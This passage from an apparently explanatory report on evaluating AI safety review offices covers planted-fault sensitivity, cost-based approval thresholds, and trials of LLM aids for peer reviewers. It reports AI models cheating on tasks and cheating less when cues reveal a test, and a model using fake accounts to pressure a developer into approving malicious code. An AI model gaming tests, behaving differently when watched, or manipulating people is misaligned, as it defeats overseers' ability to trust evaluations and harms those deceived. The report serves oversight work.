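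A smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), fits this explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The sentence revealed what the test was for as well as that it was a test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one main task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a reviewer who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how often this model cheats on that task.

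Even experts with good access can disagree about what a better result means. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

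An evaluator should record the company's conduct and the model's separately, because they need different remedies. Penalties and stricter reporting rules may stop a company from hiding failed runs, but they don't fix a model that behaves better in tests than it usually does. For that, reviewers need tests based on realistic conversations and measurements of how much the model's behavior changes with the strength of the cues that it is being tested. The company becomes responsible if it knows about such a difference and leaves it out of its submission.

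### Rising scores, steady incidents and real improvement

The broadest warning sign is a test score that improves from model to model while incidents stay as common as before. Suppose the share of unsafe answers on a hacking test falls from 20% to 5% between two models. If the test reflected real use, the newer model should cause about a quarter as many incidents for the same amount of use. If the older model caused 16 incidents in 40 million conversations, the evaluator would expect about 4 from the newer one in as many conversations. Finding 15 would be strong evidence that the test no longer measures the danger, because chance alone would produce 15 or more only about once in 50,000 times.

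Gaming is only one possible explanation. Criminals may have moved to the newer model because it is more capable, or the company may have become better at finding incidents. The incidents may also involve a danger the test never covered. The evaluator should count only incidents of the kind the test covers, use the same search for both models, and check whether the customers have changed.

Companies also make real improvements to their models in response to tests, and these can leave many of the same traces as gaming. Suppose Model K fails a hacking test, and its developer finds the gap in the filter, tries six repairs and submits the one that works best. The records will show several unsubmitted versions, repeated runs and a final score just above the pass mark. If the repair is real, Model K should also do well on new hacking tests, and the released version should match the reviewed one.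 The developer can make this much easier to confirm by including all six attempts in the submission and explaining why the first five failed.

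## Combining the measures and testing a change to the process

An evaluator can combine a decision register with an estimate of sensitivity to estimate how many unsafe models the reviewers have let through.

### Estimating the number of unsafe approvals

An invented office handled 46 submissions last year. Its reviewers approved 40 and refused 6, and a blind retest later confirmed that all six refused models were unsafe. The same reviewers had stopped 18 of 24 planted faults, a sensitivity of 75%. If they also stop 75% of real unsafe submissions, the six they stopped are about three quarters of the total:

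missed = stopped × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ sensitivity = 6 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 2

So about eight of the 46 submissions were unsafe, and about two of the 40 approved models (5%) are.

The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 55% to 88%, which implies that the reviewers missed about one to five unsafe submissions. Chance widens this range further. Even if sensitivity were exactly 75%, an office that received only six unsafe submissions would catch all of them 18% of the time, so the reviewers may have missed none.

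The estimate also assumes that real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, which matters more than the sampling error:

| If real faults are | Sensitivity to real faults | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| Much easier than planted ones | 95% | 0.3 |
| Equally hard | 75% | 2 |
| Mostly like the hardest planted ones | 59% | 4 |
| Much harder than planted ones | 40% | 9 |

Other measurements can help narrow this down. If a second team reviewed all 46 submissions and would have refused four of the approved models, the evaluator should retest those four first. If the approved models do much worse on fresh tests than on known ones, the 75% is probably too high, because those models may have been trained to pass the known tests and the planted models were not. A year without incidents adds little evidence, because two unsafe models that each had a one-in-ten chance of causing a visible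 incident would cause none 81% of the time.

Now suppose one approved model breaks into a company's network, and investigators find that the reviewers had tested for this and missed it. The reviewers have therefore missed at least one unsafe model. Whether the incident should also raise the estimate depends on how often unsafe models reveal themselves. This table gives the chance of seeing exactly one incident:

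| Unsafe models missed | If 1 in 10 causes a visible incident | If 9 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | under 0.1% |

If unsafe models rarely cause incidents, or the incidents are hard to notice, one incident suggests that more unsafe models are still in use. If nearly every unsafe model causes a visible incident, the model that caused this one is probably the only unsafe model in use.

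What the incident shows about the review also depends on its cause. If the incident involved biology and the planted faults did not, the 75% detection rate did not measure how well reviewers catch that danger, and this miss is in addition to the estimated two. If the company changed the model after approval, the incident is not evidence about the reviewers' sensitivity.

The evaluator should report the estimate with its range and assumptions. They should not average all the measurements into one grade, because high agreement could hide low sensitivity.

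### Setting the bar from the costs of the two errors

Whether two unsafe approvals in 40 is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If p is the probability that a model is unsafe, approving it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false approval. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false refusal. Refusal is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of false refusal ÷ (cost of false refusal + cost of false approval)

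If a false approval does 20 times as much harm as a false refusal, the bar is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

An office that follows this rule will refuse many safe models, because a model just above the bar is about 95% likely to be safe. Six correct refusals out of six may therefore mean that the office is too lenient. If each refused model had a 50% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all six were unsafe would be less than 2%, so the office seems to refuse only when it is fairly sure a model is unsafe. That would be fine if every submission were either clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but if many were in between, the office should have refused more of them.

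The evaluator can also infer from reviewers' decisions how they weigh the two errors. If reviewers usually approve models they rate at 10% and refuse those they rate at 12%, their threshold is about 11%, which implies that they treat a false approval as only about eight times as bad as a false refusal. Managers who believe the ratio is 20 can then see that reviewers are using a lower one.

The 5% threshold applies only when reviewers must choose between full approval and refusal. Suppose they can also approve a model with restrictions, which would remove 90% of the harm from an unsafe model and cause 30% of the loss of refusing a safe one. With the same 1-to-20 ratio, full approval has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the model is unsafe is below about 1.6%, restricted approval does from there to about 26%, and refusal does above that.

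### The same reasoning in drug trials

The FDA's usual standard lets an ineffective drug pass a trial by chance 2.5% of the time, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the threshold that would minimize the expected harm to patients. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard.

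An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. They measured the harm of each disease on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The researchers used these scores as the harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug. They applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used as the harm of approving an ineffective drug. They also counted harm during the trial, since a larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may not work and delays one that does. They then chose the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 diseases.

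Their percentages, such as the 28% for pancreatic cancer, are the chance that an ineffective drug passes the trial, not the bar in the decision rule above. Putting their costs into that rule gives 0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.07) = 91%, so a regulator should refuse a pancreatic cancer drug only if it is more than 91% likely to be ineffective. For prostate cancer, the bar is 42%. An AI review body that used the 28% as a limit on the probability of danger would be confusing two quantities.

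The results depend on strong assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave every drug a 50% chance of working before the trial and used the same side-effect cost for every disease. They also kept the mix of drugs fixed. If a looser standard led companies to test weaker drugs, more of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

### Harms that are hard to price

Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that regulators sometimes have to weigh small benefits for many patients against devastating harm to a few. This problem is worse for AI because the victims of a biological weapon may never have used the model that helped someone build it, whereas a patient with pancreatic cancer who bears the risk of a new drug also stands to gain from it.

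The risk threshold also becomes too small to use. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the process should refuse a release when the risk of catastrophe exceeds about one in a million. No reviewer can tell that risk from one in 10,000, and a short record of releases can't show which is right. The decision then depends almost entirely on how bad somebody assumed a catastrophe would be. Minimizing average loss also makes most sense for a body that makes many decisions and can recover from its mistakes, but recovery from the worst mistakes may be impossible.

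A defender of the cost rule can reply that any body that approves a model with some chance of catastrophe has implicitly decided that the benefits are worth the risk, even if it refuses to put a number on the harm. This is a good reason to calculate the number its decision implies, but not to base approval on that calculation alone. For the most severe dangers, it is safer to set fixed conditions, such as requiring safeguards to have survived a specified attack, and to use the cost rule only for models that meet them.

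### Assigning the old and new procedures at random

An office that misses too many unsafe models might add a second reading of the evidence or give reviewers an AI assistant. Comparing results before and after the change is unreliable because the submissions may have changed too. If the office instead randomly assigns submissions or reviewers to the old or new procedure, as in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors, any difference in results must come from the procedure or from chance.

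Assigning submissions gives the office more units to compare, but reviewers who work under both procedures may carry habits from one to the other and make the difference look smaller. Assigning reviewers avoids this, but in an office of six, one unusually good reviewer can decide the result.

In either case, the evaluator should compare everyone assigned to the new procedure with everyone assigned to the old one, whether or not they followed it, because reviewers who choose to use a new tool are often more careful.

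### Trials of AI help for peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large randomized trial run in October and November 2024 on reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The researchers built a system of five AI models that read a finished review and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered, and rude remarks. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. In total, they selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 without it.

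Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. On average, revised reviews grew by 80 words, but being assigned to the feedback group added only 14. The 14-word figure is the fair measure of the feedback's effect, because the reviewers who revised also tended to have submitted early.

Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 reviews in which the reviewer had followed most of the feedback. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. Because of how the reviews were selected, this result does not measure how often the feedback works. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers in the feedback group and 30.8% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. Even a significant difference would not have shown that the decisions were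 better, since nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

A newer trial found almost no effect on decisions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied two policies at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

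| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The permissive policy produced reviews that were 7% longer and had slightly higher ratings. Adjusting for length cut the difference in ratings from 0.08 to 0.04. In a second comparison, the researchers assigned reviewers at random and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Reviews under the permissive policy were again longer, but their quality ratings were no higher.

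Many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. In a sample of reviews, a detector of AI-written text classified 48% as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. The policies changed behavior by only about 13 percentage points on this measure. The trial is good evidence that the choice of policy hardly affects scores, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using a language model, because it could miss a moderate effect when use differed so little between the groups.

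Two more studies began in 2026, but neither appears to have published results. For each paper, NeurIPS is randomly assigning volunteers to review without help, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and structured guidance. Area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. For EMNLP, a conference on language technology, the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes an optional survey on the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews. The description doesn't mention random assignment, so the study may compare AI tools without showing whether they improve a conference's decisions.

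### Outcomes that measure quality

Review quality was hard to measure in all these trials. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment from NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. They also cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that researchers had inserted. Area chairs could easily have rated many of the other 78 highly even though they missed the error.

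| Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Planted faults stopped and clean submissions approved | Correct decisions |
| Verdicts of a blind retest | Correct decisions, if the retest is sound |
| Incidents for a given amount of use | Correct approvals, but slowly |
| Factual accuracy of the review | One part of quality |
| Agreement between teams | Consistency |
| Ratings by managers or area chairs | Impressions, which length can inflate |
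| Length, politeness and number of revisions | Effort and style |

A tool can also appear to succeed because it is evaluated on its own scale. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an assistant that flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews of language-technology papers. The reviews scored better after reviewers edited them, but on the assistant's own scale. The organizers plan to check whether authors complain less about the reviews they receive. That test is more independent, although authors may complain less simply because reviewers are kinder.

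An office may also want to test AI systems as reviewers in their own right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews of journal articles better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers scored papers an average of 0.45 points higher after a language model rewrote them without improving the science. They also found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did.

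These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can perform very well until applicants learn what it tends to approve. A short trial ends before applicants have learned this, so it may overstate the lasting benefit. The office should repeat the planted-fault test a year after adopting an AI reviewer, including some faulty submissions deliberately polished to win its approval.

### A trial that a small office could run

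The invented office misses about two unsafe models a year, which is too few to compare procedures by counting incidents, but it can compare them using planted faults. To detect an improvement in sensitivity from 75% to 90% with 80% power, it would need about 97 faulty models under each procedure. If two separate teams review each model, one under each procedure, the whole trial needs only 97 models. At 24 a year, that would take about four years.

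Large improvements are much easier to detect. If the current procedure caught only half of the faults and the new one caught 90%, the same paired design would need only about 17 faulty models. A small office should therefore test big changes first. The trial also needs clean submissions, like any planted-fault test.

The office can then use the 1-to-20 ratio to help decide whether to adopt the change. Raising sensitivity from 75% to 90% would stop about 1.2 more of the eight unsafe submissions each year, which at that ratio is as valuable as avoiding 24 false refusals. The new procedure would be worthwhile unless it led the office to refuse more than 24 extra safe models a year, or caused delays that did as much harm.

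### What to measure first

This schedule assumes about 40 approvals a year:

| When | What to do | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Fix the standard for "unsafe", open the decision register, and start recording forecasts | Little cost, and nobody can reconstruct these records later |
| First six months | Plant easy faults in the documents, and compare released versions with reviewed ones | Quick warning of basic failures |
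| By the end of the first year | Test 24 planted faults and 12 clean submissions, have a second team review every submission, and retest refused models | A rough sensitivity, a minimum error rate and a first estimate of missed cases |
| Whenever an incident occurs | Trace it to the review file | A likely cause, but not an error rate |
| Second to fourth year | Score forecasts of common misbehavior, and finish a randomized trial of a moderate improvement | Useful results, sooner if other offices take part |
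| About eight years | Reach 299 approvals without a failure | An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, if someone would have noticed every failure |
| Ten years or more | Compare incidents after early and late assessments | About 400 approvals, enough only to detect a doubling from 10% to 20% |

This office would need more than a century to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, so it has to pool its data with others or leave the question unanswered. Pooling is easiest for planted faults. Four offices that shared 97 faulty models and used the same scoring rule could finish the four-year trial in one year, if each office compared the old and new procedures among its own reviewers and nobody leaked the answers.
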